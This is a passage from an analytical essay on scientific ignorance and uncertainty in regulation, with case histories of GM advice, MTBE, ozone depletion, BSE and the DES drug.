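Institutions can hide ignorance more easily when the rules for giving advice leave no room to mention it. Wynne quotes an exchange between two official British bodies at a public meeting in London in 2001. The Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE) assessed genetically modified organisms, and the government had set up the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission to take a broader view.

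A member of the commission asked the chair of ACRE whether people could reasonably worry about "unknown unknowns" in genetically modified plants. The chair asked which unknowns. The member replied that nobody could specify them in advance, and that people had only their experience of other technologies to go on. The chair said that it was then impossible to respond. The member asked whether ACRE should at least warn ministers that there might be effects it couldn't address. The chair refused, saying that scientists have to be specific and can't proceed from "imaginings from some fevered brow".

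The chair had a point, because no laboratory can test for a hazard without a description, and a warning that fits every product equally well gives a minister no reason to refuse one and approve another. But the last question was about the wording of advice, which required no test. ACRE could have told ministers which effects it had examined and that its conclusion covered only those. Otherwise, a minister can easily read "we found no risk" as "there is no risk". The questioner's appeal to other technologies was also more specific than the chair allowed. Wynne argues that we can say when ignorance is likely to be greater even if we can't say what we don't know, for instance when companies hurry products to market from a young and fast-moving science.

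This account of the exchange comes from Wynne, who shared the questioner's view, but the disagreement was public. In June 2001, *Advisory format facing hurdles* (Davis, 2001) reported that Robin Grove-White, a member of the commission and a colleague of Wynne's at Lancaster, named disregard for the unknown as one of three obstacles to the government's new advisory system.

Wynne thinks that officials avoid admitting ignorance because they believe their authority rests on appearing to be in control, and that they excuse their silence by saying the public would panic. He replies that people deal with unexpected hazards every day without panicking. When officials do admit to "scientific uncertainty", he says, they usually mean that a little more research will restore control. The Cumbrian case gives him some support. One farmer's own theory about the contamination was "we don't know". Farmers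 lost trust in the scientists partly because the forecast was wrong, but also because the scientists had been so certain and never admitted the error.

### Knowledge in another discipline

Decision-makers are often ignorant of things that someone else knows. The European Environment Agency therefore distinguishes *institutional ignorance*, where relevant information exists in society but isn't available to those who decide, from *societal ignorance*, where nobody has it. It finds institutional ignorance in most of its fourteen case histories and societal ignorance in many of them. Better communication between specialists can remedy institutional ignorance but doesn't help with societal ignorance, for which the Agency recommends research and more diverse and adaptable technologies.

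MTBE (methyl tert-butyl ether) is a clear case of institutional ignorance. Refiners added it to petrol to replace lead and make engines burn more cleanly. According to the Agency, the people who approved it relied on knowledge of engines, combustion and air pollution, which made the additive look like a simple solution to a serious problem. But MTBE also persists in groundwater and makes the water taste and smell unpleasant. This information was available when MTBE was introduced, and regulators essentially disregarded it. American regulators also underestimated how much petrol leaks from filling-station tanks, and so how much MTBE would reach the water. They gave little formal attention to alternatives such as bioethanol or better engines.

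Foreseeing the trouble required no new research, since a water chemist on the panel could have asked what happens when a tank leaks. The Agency describes other regulators who similarly came to rely too heavily on one discipline. Clinicians who dealt with the immediate injuries from asbestos and radiation strongly influenced safety standards, and the slower diseases received much less attention.

The hill sheep case may be another example of ignorance produced by an institution. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known how caesium behaves in upland soils and had told the government at the time, but that physical scientists dominated the official advisory bodies and ignored them. Wynne left this claim open for further research, and hindsight may have shaped the ecologists' memories. If their account is true, some scientists already knew enough to expect the long restrictions that surprised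 the ministry.

The Agency's term also fits poorly when someone sent the information to a ministry and the ministry set it aside, because the ministry had it available. Calling this institutional ignorance is still useful if it leads people to ask why the warning had no effect, but the term shouldn't make a bad decision look unavoidable. Ignored warnings need a different remedy from missing knowledge, because adding a water chemist to the panel helps only if the other members will listen.

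### Ignorance or concealment?

The MTBE regulators left a question out without trying to deceive anyone, but other people have created ignorance on purpose. The historian Robert Proctor made this a field of study called *agnotology*, which Peels (2017), in *Ignorance*, defines as the study of ignorance or doubt that governments or influential companies deliberately cause or maintain. The usual example is the doubt the tobacco industry created about the effects of smoking. David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran the US workplace safety agency, described in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008) how other industries used similar methods to fight regulation. His title adapts a line from a 1969 tobacco company memo, "Doubt is our product". In a related case from the European Environment Agency's histories, opponents of controls on benzene kept objecting that there was no evidence from animals,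 even after scientists had firmly established that it causes cancer in people. A research group at Sussex argues more generally, in STEPS Centre's *Towards a more convivial politics of science*, that calls for "further research" allow problematic practices to continue for longer.

ACRE's chair made the knowledge look more complete than it was because he or she wouldn't mention possible harms that nobody could name. Tobacco companies did the opposite. They manufactured doubt by exaggerating the gaps in the evidence for a harm that scientists had named and measured, which made a risk look like uncertainty. A general demand that experts admit more doubt would have corrected ACRE's omission but helped the tobacco companies.

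One objection to Wynne's approach is that it blurs the line between unintended and deliberate ignorance. If every institution constructs ignorance, then a ministry that borrows the wrong soil model and a company that pays to create doubt seem to be doing much the same thing. The Cumbrian farmers blurred the line themselves. Some said the scientists had known all along how long the contamination would last, and others said they were too arrogant to see what they didn't know. Wynne noticed the contradiction, but he was more interested in what the accusations had in common, the farmers' sense that outsiders threatened their way of life. That may well explain why people held both views, but an inquiry would still need other evidence to decide which was true.

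It can be hard to tell whether an institution is hiding data or never collected it. When the farmers asked the agriculture ministry for caesium measurements taken on the fell tops before Chernobyl, it first referred them to a document that contained only later measurements, and then to older ones from the lowland coast. Either the ministry was withholding readings from the fells, or nobody had taken any, even after the fire of 1957. One farmer suspected that officials deliberately avoided monitoring so that nobody could produce evidence against them.

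Wynne's approach has an advantage here over a simple search for liars, which would miss officials who have no result to conceal. Some would rather not know and so never order the measurement, while others never think of measuring. Historians can sometimes distinguish the two using memos and budgets, if these show that someone proposed a survey and someone else refused it. For the farmers, it mattered more whether any readings existed. A disclosure law would have forced the ministry to release any it was hiding, but if there were none, only a duty to monitor the fells could have helped.

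## Could ozone depletion have been foreseen?

For more than forty years, nobody looked for evidence that CFCs damage the ozone layer, so nobody could have hidden any. This standard example of ignorance includes two surprises, one in 1974 and one in 1985. Between those years, scientists had described the hazard and governments were discussing it, but nearly everyone was wrong about where the damage would appear and how fast.

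### A gas chosen for its safety

In 1929 Thomas Midgley of General Motors surveyed chemicals for use in refrigerators and recommended CFC-12 and CFC-11, which were efficient, non-toxic and non-flammable. Du Pont began making CFC-12 the next year. Scientists already knew a good deal about the ozone layer. As Joe Farman recounted in his chapter for the European Environment Agency, they had measured ozone from the Arctic Circle to New Zealand, and in 1930 Chapman published the first theory of how it forms in the atmosphere. Laboratory papers published in 1907 and 1934 reported that chlorine helps light break down ozone.

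The findings that could have led to a warning therefore existed, but they were scattered across several disciplines. In the MTBE case, by contrast, one water chemist could have supplied the answer. In 1934 no specialist knew that CFCs would reach the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about 11 kilometres up and holds most of the ozone, or that they would release chlorine there.

Farman imagined a conventional risk assessment of CFCs in 1965. He thought the assessors would have found no known grounds for concern, since the gases were inert and people had released them for over thirty years without apparent harm. They might have admitted they didn't know what became of the gases in the air and listed topics for research. If anyone had brought up the old laboratory work, the others would have replied that ozone outnumbers CFCs by at least 10,000 to one at the relevant heights.

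But anyone could have asked where CFCs go without having thought of ozone. The question became more pressing as spray cans became common. Industry released about 30 kilotonnes of the two CFCs from 1930 to 1948, and more than 500 kilotonnes in 1970 alone. Farman wrote that researchers should have investigated how CFCs absorb ultraviolet and infrared light, how much of them the air contains, and what they break down into. Chemists could have studied how CFCs absorb light in an ordinary laboratory, so a warning some years before 1974 seems possible. Still, hindsight makes it easy to pick those three topics from what Farman expected would have been a long list.

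Using a new detector for tiny traces of gas, the British scientist James Lovelock and his colleagues reported in 1973 that CFCs had spread worldwide and that virtually all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Lovelock saw no hazard in this. Ozone loss was already a concern, because scientists had warned in 1970 that exhaust from supersonic airliners might damage the ozone layer, but nobody had thought of CFCs as a cause.

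### How chlorine destroys ozone

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland made that connection in June 1974. CFC molecules are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Air currents therefore carry them up into the stratosphere over a period of years. There they meet short-wave ultraviolet light, which the ozone layer keeps from reaching the ground, and this light knocks chlorine atoms off them. The free chlorine attacks ozone in a pair of reactions, which Pollock, in *Ozone and CFC's*, sets out:

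Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. A free oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone, then bonds with the oxygen atom the chlorine took, releasing the chlorine to react again. The net reaction is O₃ + O → 2O₂.

This cycle answers the 10,000-to-one objection. Chlorine is a catalyst and survives the reaction, so one atom can repeat the cycle thousands of times before another compound binds it. If each atom destroyed only one ozone molecule, CFCs could remove only a few molecules in every 10,000. CFCs were able to reach the ozone layer because of the same stability that made them safe in a kitchen.

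From 1974 the problem was one of uncertainty, because the size of the loss depended on reaction rates that scientists were still measuring.

### Banning the spray can

In December 1974 Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in aerosols. Morris's *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* reports that American consumers boycotted the cans in 1975 and manufacturers rushed to sell substitutes. The United States then banned CFCs as aerosol propellants. Accounts date the ban to 1976, 1977 or 1978, probably because the announcement, the regulations and their enforcement came in different years. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar action.

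The head of the US Food and Drug Administration called the decision to ban CFC aerosols "a simple case of negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk". Officials can reason this way without knowing the probability of harm when they lose little by being wrong. Deodorant, for example, works as well from a stick as from a can. The argument was weaker for refrigerators, where CFCs served a valuable purpose, and the ban did not cover them.

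In the European Environment Agency volume, Farman called these measures the "first, and last" unequivocal use of the precautionary principle in the ozone story, because governments took them before the evidence was compelling. Their effect was modest. Releases had already fallen in the downturn that followed the oil crisis, and plastic foam makers soon increased their CFC use by as much as the aerosol industry had cut. In 1980 European governments agreed to cut aerosol use by 30% and freeze production capacity, but the freeze did little to limit production because most plants were running well below capacity. Du Pont had promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed a health hazard, but it denied until 1986 that such evidence existed.

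### The hole over Antarctica

By the early 1980s ozone depletion seemed to have become less urgent. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that scientists expected the world's total ozone to fall by only about 1% a decade. They thought the effect would appear first about 40 kilometres up, and would take ten years or more to show in measurements of the total. In March 1985 governments agreed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to do research and exchange information but set no limits on CFCs.

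Two months later, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported measurements from Halley Bay, a British station in Antarctica. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, 100 of which equal a layer one millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. Spring values in Antarctica had been around 300 units in the 1950s, according to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. At Halley Bay the October value was still about 300 in 1975, but by 1984 it was below 200, a loss of a third. This was far more severe than anyone had predicted, although the forecast of 1% isn't directly comparable because it was a global average, while the Halley Bay figure is for one place in one month.

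Farman and colleagues pointed out that recent forecasts came from one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of air. The column was at 30° north, but people often accepted the results by default as estimates for the whole world. The Cumbrian scientists made a similar mistake when they applied a model of clay soils to peat.

The models also lacked the chemistry of the Antarctic winter. Elsewhere, most of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere is held in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over Antarctica, which becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. The two compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine in a form that sunlight easily splits. When the sun returns in spring, it frees large amounts of chlorine within weeks.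 There are still few free oxygen atoms to complete the cycle above, but chlorine monoxide (ClO) can also react with bromine monoxide or with itself, which frees the chlorine to destroy more ozone.

Models in the early 1980s included reactions between gases but not those on cloud particles. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed these cloud reactions in 1986, and research flights in 1987 provided definitive evidence that chlorine was responsible for the ozone loss. Until then, some scientists thought the cause might be ozone-poor air rising from below or the solar cycle.

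The ozone hole was a case of ignorance within a problem that everyone was treating as uncertainty. It seemed improbable only because the models lacked the reactions that cause it. A sensitivity test would not have helped, because varying the reaction rates in a model cannot add a missing reaction. Bhartia and McPeters call the hole a "black swan", Nassim Taleb's term for a very improbable event with major effects. The term is misleading here because severe ozone loss was to be expected with that much chlorine in such cold air, and the hole has come back every year.

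But governments could have limited the ozone hole without foreseeing it. If they had cut CFC production sharply in response to the 1974 warning, they would also have reduced the damage over Antarctica. The low forecasts mattered because they made delay seem to carry little risk.

### What happened to NASA's readings?

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. In the usual story, its software rejected the low Antarctic readings as bad data, and NASA discovered them only after Farman's paper appeared. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt often told this story until he looked for a reference and found that it was only mostly true (*What did NASA know?*, 2017).

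Bhartia and McPeters worked on the satellite data. The software used 21 standard ozone profiles, with totals from 200 to 650 units, to interpret each reading. It flagged readings far outside that range as unreliable but didn't delete them. Processing ran months behind, so the team did not reach the readings for October 1983 until June 1984 (Schmidt gives August). By their account, staff noticed the problem within hours. They suspected a fault in the satellite, ruled it out, and looked for ground measurements for comparison.

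The South Pole station had reported normal ozone, about twice what the satellite showed. Those readings were wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument, but the station's scientists did not withdraw them until 1986. The Halley Bay data would have supported the satellite readings, but the British team had not sent them to the international archive. In October 1984, new South Pole readings agreed with the satellite. The NASA team submitted a summary in December to a conference due the following August, but Farman's paper came out in May, before the conference.

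The two groups had nearly made contact earlier. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to NASA to ask whether satellite data could confirm values of around 200 units. The letter went to a centre that measured ozone with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that anyone there passed it to the satellite team. That team had not yet processed the data in any case.

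Farman was less forgiving, saying in an oral history interview, which a reader quoted beneath Gavin Schmidt's article, that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data while nobody looked. Bhartia and McPeters have their own team's reputation to defend, but Schmidt later added a copy of the conference summary, which supports their account. In his chapter for the European Environment Agency, Farman also acknowledges that NASA scientists were already re-examining the flagged values. It is therefore accurate to say that the values were flagged and set aside for checking, but not that they were deleted or denied. From mid-1984 until the following spring, the ignorance was institutional, because the British and American teams each held evidence that the other needed.

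### Montreal and the slow recovery

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the first treaty to limit production and use of CFCs, on 16 September 1987. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later called it an application of the precautionary principle. Morris agrees, because the science was still unsettled. An American expedition to Antarctica in 1986 had concluded only that chemistry "probably plays an important role" in the ozone hole.

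Farman thought that events had overtaken the negotiators, and wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* (1990) that an end to the problem seemed in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". Bhartia and McPeters, however, note that plans to phase out the gases predated the discovery of the hole, which arguably did not influence the signing directly. Morris is right that governments acted before scientists had settled the cause, but this precaution came very late, thirteen years after the first warning and with severe damage already visible.

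The treaty was also too weak at first. According to Farman's chapter for the European Environment Agency, governments did not agree until 1995 on controls strict enough to ever bring chlorine and bromine back to their late-1970s level. Recovery is slow because CFC-12 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years, so 37% of any amount released is still in the air a century later.

The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

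Weather makes single years a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, and reports an estimate that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

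People can still delay the recovery, as they did with the unexpected CFC-11 emissions that scientists found in 2018. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because its negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Wynne would call this leakage rate indeterminate. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that leakage from these uses is delaying the recovery.

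## Was BSE unforeseen, or foreseen and dismissed?

Stirling lists bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", alongside CFCs as a surprise that came from ignorance. The European Environment Agency also cites it as an example of societal ignorance, in which nobody has the knowledge. The label fits BSE less well than CFCs. Nobody predicted the cattle disease, but as soon as vets had identified it, senior British officials realised that people might catch it. This was nine years before the first human cases came to light.

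BSE destroys the brain and is always fatal. Pathologists at a government laboratory in Weybridge identified it in 1986. According to APHA (2025), the British animal health agency, the epidemic peaked in 1992 with over 36,000 cases, and the United Kingdom has had more than 180,000. The human form is variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (variant CJD). NCJDRSU's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025), the national surveillance unit's register, lists 178 British deaths from it. Deaths peaked at 28 in 2000, and the last was in 2016. NCJDRSU's *Variant CJD Cases Worldwide* (2022) lists 55 cases in other countries.

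### Feeding cattle to cattle

Since at least the early twentieth century, renderers had processed slaughterhouse waste into protein meal for animal feed, so cattle ate the remains of sheep and other cattle. People knew that this could spread disease. *‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, Van Zwanenberg and Millstone's chapter in the Agency's 2001 volume, reports that in 1979 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended minimum processing standards for renderers. The Labour government lost an election before it could act, and the Conservatives withdrew the proposed rules as unnecessary and too restrictive.

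A second warning came from the United States. Scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, belongs to the same family as BSE and CJD. In the mid-1970s the US Department of Agriculture decided to keep sheep and goats with scrapie, or exposed to it, out of human food and animal feed. It wanted to protect other flocks, but was also concerned that scrapie might be linked to CJD in people. Britain, where scrapie was endemic, did nothing similar.

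Neither warning described BSE. The Royal Commission was worried about pathogens in general, and the proposed standards might not have stopped BSE, because the agent that causes it survives heat that kills bacteria. The American rule would have prevented BSE only if the disease came from scrapie, which scientists have never established. Before 1986, then, nobody had foreseen a new brain disease of cattle, but people had foreseen that some infection could spread through feed, which would have been enough to justify regulating the renderers.

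### What officials knew in 1986

The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, which was already restricting the Cumbrian sheep, also handled BSE. Its scientists soon confirmed that contaminated feed was spreading the disease, but they knew little else. The American neurologist Stanley Prusiner had proposed in 1982 that an abnormal protein, which he called a prion, causes scrapie, but many other scientists still suspected a virus. Nobody knew whether BSE had come from sheep or arisen in cattle, which parts of a cow were infectious, or whether people would be safe below some dose. No test could reliably detect the disease in a live animal before symptoms appeared, so infected cattle that looked healthy entered the food supply.

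Officials took comfort from the fact that people had long eaten sheep with scrapie, with no evidence that anyone had caught CJD from them. If BSE was scrapie in cattle, they reasoned, beef should be safe too. They were assuming that BSE came from scrapie and that scrapie would behave the same way after jumping to a new species. Experiments published in 1987 indicated that nobody could predict which animals a strain of scrapie would infect after such a jump. Unlike the Cumbrian scientists, the ministry's officials knew that their inference from sheep to cattle might fail. Early in 1988 the under secretary responsible for animal health told colleagues that there was no evidence of human infection but "we cannot say there is no risk".

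These were serious gaps in knowledge about an outcome that officials had already named. The officials thought the probability of human infection was acceptably slight, but had no sound basis for any figure. By the Agency's own definitions, this was uncertainty, and it was "societal ignorance" only in the everyday sense that nobody knew the answer.

Ignorance in the strict sense may still account for some of the deaths. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, severe critics of the ministry, accept that people had already eaten many infected cattle by November 1986. Some of the 178 may have caught the disease before anyone could have warned them, but there is no way to tell how many.

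### The price of caution

The ministry could have responded in many ways, at very different costs. To eliminate the disease, it would have had to slaughter almost every cow in Britain, because nearly all dairy herds had eaten suspect feed and most beef cattle were bred from dairy herds. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone put the cost at £12–15 billion. Compensation for 12 million cattle at £865 each comes to £10.4 billion, and the rest covers slaughter, incineration and lost jobs.

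At the other extreme, the ministry could have removed only visibly ill cattle. Vets recorded about 1,200 of these in 1987 and the first half of 1988, and farmers sold most of them for human food. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that compensation, at no more than £1,000 an animal, would have cost about £1.5 million. The recorded cases alone would have cost at most about £1.2 million, but the true number of sick cattle was almost certainly higher.

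Suppose the government was willing to spend £1 million to prevent a death. Removing the sick cattle would then have been worthwhile if it prevented two deaths on average, for example if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing 2,000. Slaughtering the herd would have had to prevent at least 12,000 deaths on average. Officials couldn't calculate either average, but they didn't need a precise probability to see that the cheaper measure was much easier to justify. Their decision not to slaughter the herd also looks right in hindsight, because even if slaughter had prevented all 178 deaths, it would have cost more than £67 million for each.

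The £1.5 million leaves out the cost that worried ministers most. If Britain admitted that its beef might be dangerous, other countries might stop buying it, and by 1996 beef exports were worth £700 million a year. A fair comparison would weigh the benefit of removing sick cattle against £1.5 million plus the risk of losing the export trade. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone acknowledge the fear of lost exports but treat it mainly as a sign of the ministry's bias. Losing exports was also a real cost to the country, but to avoid it, ministers left people exposed to a danger without telling them.

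### From secrecy to the offal ban

At first the ministry mostly controlled information. In December 1986 it told the Weybridge scientists not to discuss BSE with outsiders, and in early 1987 it restricted news of the disease even within the State Veterinary Service. Officials decided not to make farmers report cases, partly because the public might conclude that meat or milk was dangerous. Most doctors and researchers, and senior people in other departments, did not learn of BSE until early 1988. The ministry had deliberately created this institutional ignorance. Because consumers did not know about the problem, there was also no public argument about how much safety was worth paying for, which would have been a case of ambiguity.

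In February 1988, as cases and press interest grew, officials changed their minds and recommended slaughtering sick cattle and compensating the owners. They argued privately that the government would be held responsible if BSE turned out to infect people. John MacGregor, the agriculture minister, refused. According to his private secretary, he wanted to know what savings would pay for the compensation and thought the policy would make the export position much worse. He also noted that the ministry had been refusing compensation to sugar beet growers who made the same argument.

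The ministry told the government's chief medical officer about BSE in March 1988, 17 months after learning of the disease. It told him because ministers wanted his support for leaving sick cattle in the food supply, but he insisted on an expert committee instead. The committee, chaired by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, called at its first meeting on 20 June for sick cattle to be kept out of food and feed and for farmers to be compensated.

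On the same day, the ministry announced that it would ban feeding ruminant protein to ruminants, such as cattle and sheep. Pigs and poultry could still eat it, because they were the renderers' main market and nobody knew whether they could catch BSE. The chief veterinary officer, Keith Meldrum, admitted this in private. Traces of the pig and poultry feed then contaminated cattle feed for about six years, which greatly prolonged the epidemic. British renderers also doubled their exports of meat and bone meal to the rest of the European Community, from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 tonnes in 1989, and that summer Britain refused the European Commission's request to stop them.

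Southwood's committee proposed no controls on infected cattle that still looked healthy. He explained in 1996 that a ban on eating cattle brains had seemed "a no-goer", because the ministry already thought the committee's proposals revolutionary. The ministry did ban brains and certain other offal from human food in November 1989, after makers of pet food and meat products had said they would remove such offal anyway. By one estimate, between mid-1988 and the end of 1989 people ate 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the incubation period.

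The ban covered the tissues that were easiest to remove and least valuable. It did not cover lymph nodes, which were almost certainly highly infectious, and it exempted calves under six months old. It was a sensible, cheap way to reduce exposure, and the ministry's scientists made sure senior officials knew it would not end exposure. But ministers told the public that it kept all potentially contaminated material out of food.

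### "No evidence of harm"

From 1990, scientists found that domestic cats could catch BSE from food. Cats don't catch scrapie, the sheep disease, so BSE evidently behaved differently, and scrapie's harmlessness to humans was no longer a good reason to think BSE was harmless too. In May 1990 the government's new advisory committee on these diseases warned that nobody could justifiably say there was no risk to humans. In June the agriculture minister assured Parliament that there was clear scientific evidence that British beef was "perfectly safe".

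The government repeatedly pointed out that there was no evidence of harm. The European Environment Agency calls this a classic case of reading "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm", because for much of the time nobody was looking. The ministry's early position depended on cows not passing BSE to their calves, but research on this did not begin until 1989 and eventually found that they did. Researchers did not start testing whether scrapie could give cattle BSE until 1996, although the argument from sheep depended on it. Nobody surveyed the cattle going into food to find out how many were infected without symptoms. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone add that such a survey would have been fairly cheap and that the ministry was extraordinarily reluctant to share infected brains with senior American scientists.

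Suppose, for illustration, that infected cows pass BSE to one calf in ten. If researchers follow 30 calves of infected cows until the disease would have appeared, the chance that every calf stays healthy is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty healthy calves would therefore be good evidence that the rate is lower than one in ten. If researchers follow no calves, they will find no sick ones whatever the true rate, so the absence of cases is not evidence that the rate is low.

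The lack of human cases in 1990 was weak evidence that BSE was harmless to people. Diseases of this family take years to produce symptoms, so doctors would probably have seen no variant CJD even if thousands of people had already been infected. Monitoring for human cases was worth doing, but it could not have given an early answer. Animal experiments and cattle surveys could have provided answers sooner, but the ministry delayed or never ordered many of them.

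Doctors began to find an unusual form of CJD in exceptionally young people in 1995. In March 1996 the advisory committee concluded that BSE in food was the most probable cause, and all British beef exports stopped. The hazard's existence was no longer in serious doubt, but its size was still uncertain. In 1999 one scientist thought there might be no more than another 100 cases, or eventually up to a million. The outcome so far is near the bottom of that range. More cases may still appear, because the last British patient had a genetic type not seen in earlier confirmed cases, and people of that type may take longer to fall ill.

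### Did officials believe what they said?

In January 1998 the Labour government set up a public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips. It took evidence from more than 600 witnesses and reported in October 2000. By then variant CJD had killed 80 people, according to The Independent's *Portrait of a nation fed a diet of reassurances*. Phillips criticised the government for putting reassurance first, and described an approach to public information "whose object was sedation". But he found that ministers had wanted to protect human health and that the ministry had not favoured farmers over consumers. He thought most of the policies were right, though often late or badly enforced.

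Phillips attributed much of the failure to what people privately believed. The Independent quotes his finding that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", even though many could see the potential danger. These officials had listed the outcome and accepted that they could not rule it out, but acted as if its probability were zero, so a better list of possible harms would have made no difference to them.

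Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find Phillips's kinder conclusions difficult to reconcile with the evidence he collected. In *Mad Cow Disease*, Millstone and Van Zwanenberg (2007) charge that the government cared more about supporting agricultural markets and limiting public spending than about health. MacGregor's refusal in February 1988 supports them, since the recorded reasons were about money and trade, but a minister who sincerely thought the danger remote could be expected to refuse too. Phillips is more convincing about what officials believed, while his critics are more convincing about how officials came to believe it so firmly on so little evidence. A ministry responsible for both food safety and the prosperity of farming had a strong incentive to find the argument from sheep persuasive.

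The critics' strongest argument is that the reassurances discouraged later precautions. Once the ministry had said that beef was entirely safe, any new control implied that it had been wrong. In September 1989 officials discussed mechanically recovered meat, the scraps that machines strip from bones, which could contain infectious nerve tissue. They recognised the possible danger and, according to the minutes, "agreed not to raise it". In 1990 environmental health officers asked for a rule that slaughtermen remove the meat from a cow's head before opening the skull, to keep brain tissue off it. The rule would have cost very little, but civil servants persuaded ministers to refuse it because it would lead to demands for further controls. The reassurance also reached the staff who enforced the rules. In 1995 inspectors made unannounced visits to abattoirs and found 48% of them breaking the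 offal regulations. A representative of the enforcement staff said they had been given the message that there probably wasn't a problem.

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone think that a ministry which had admitted some danger from the start could have introduced such measures more easily. This is plausible, although candour in 1988 might also have ended Britain's export trade eight years earlier. They also report that European governments which gave food safety and promoting farming to separate bodies, such as Austria's, were generally more cautious about BSE than those which combined them, such as Ireland's. But Ireland had far more BSE than Austria and a much larger beef industry to protect, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of separating the two responsibilities. Britain separated them when it created the Food Standards Agency in 2000.

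## How did hormone-disrupting chemicals pass safety tests?

Scientists tested many hormone-disrupting chemicals, but mainly by giving animals high doses and checking those same animals for death, cancer or visible deformity. The damage often appeared in the offspring, years later, or at far lower doses. In the BSE case, by contrast, British officials found no evidence of harm to people partly because they had ordered so few studies.

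Hormones are chemical signals that work in tiny amounts. Oestrogen, for example, switches genes on or off by attaching to receptors in a cell. In an adult, most effects of extra oestrogen fade when the supply stops, but in an embryo the same signals direct the building of organs, so an extra dose at the wrong moment can alter an organ for life. Ana Soto, a biologist at Tufts University, explains this difference in *The Toxic Origins of Disease* (Gross, 2007). An endocrine disruptor is a chemical from outside the body that imitates, blocks or otherwise interferes with hormones.

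Toxicologists traditionally assume that "the dose makes the poison". They look for the lowest dose that harms animals, or the highest that doesn't, and divide it by a safety factor to get a limit for people. In the 1980s the lowest dose of bisphenol A, a building block of hard plastics, known to cause harm was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. American regulators divided by 1,000 and set the limit at 50 micrograms. This calculation is reasonable only if smaller doses always do less harm. Nobody tested whether the 50-microgram dose was safe, as the biologist Fred vom Saal complained to Gross.

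Regulators also ask for fewer tests when exposure is low. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2025) asks for studies of reproduction, development and long-term toxicity for an ingredient in plastic if 5 to 60 milligrams of it pass into each kilogram of food. It asks for fewer studies if less passes into the food. Fewer tests cost less and use fewer animals, but they could miss a chemical that acts like a hormone at low doses.

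### DES and the daughters

Charles Dodds and colleagues first made diethylstilboestrol (DES), a cheap synthetic oestrogen, in 1938. Nobody patented it, and companies sold it under more than 200 brand names after very little testing. From the 1940s doctors gave it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage because they believed that a fall in oestrogen was the cause, although doctors now regard the fall as a consequence of miscarriage.

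In 1953 Dieckmann and colleagues published a randomised trial in which DES did no better than a placebo. Doctors kept prescribing it, and one manufacturer recommended it for all pregnancies. In 1978 other researchers reanalysed the trial data, using statistical methods that had been available in 1953, and found that DES had increased the risk of the outcomes it was supposed to prevent.

By then doctors knew of a worse problem. In 1970 Arthur Herbst and a colleague at Massachusetts General Hospital reported a rare vaginal cancer in seven young women, an age group in which the hospital had never seen it. One patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES while pregnant and wondered whether it mattered, as UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* recounts. Herbst's team found an eighth patient and compared the eight with 32 matched women who did not have the cancer. The European Environment Agency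 gives these results:

| | Mother took DES | Mother did not take DES |
|---|---|---|
| 8 patients | 7 | 1 |
| 32 controls | 0 | 32 |

If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance that all seven exposed women would be among the eight patients is about 1 in 2.3 million. UChicago Medicine says that one control was also exposed, which would make the chance of a result this lopsided about 1 in 300,000. The study could be convincing despite its small size because the cancer was so rare in young women and nearly every patient had been exposed.

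A study that followed exposed babies from birth might easily have missed the cancer, which struck fewer than 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, researchers who followed 1,000 daughters for twenty years would have a 37% chance of seeing no case. Herbst also happened to work at a hospital where two enthusiasts for DES had run their early experiments, so many local women had taken it. According to the European Environment Agency's chapter on DES, doctors might never have recognised the danger if the patients had gone to several hospitals. They would probably also have missed the much more common deformities of the womb and cervix in DES daughters, which cause miscarriages and premature births.

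The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against DES in pregnancy within months of Herbst's 1971 paper. Some European countries took up to 12 years longer.

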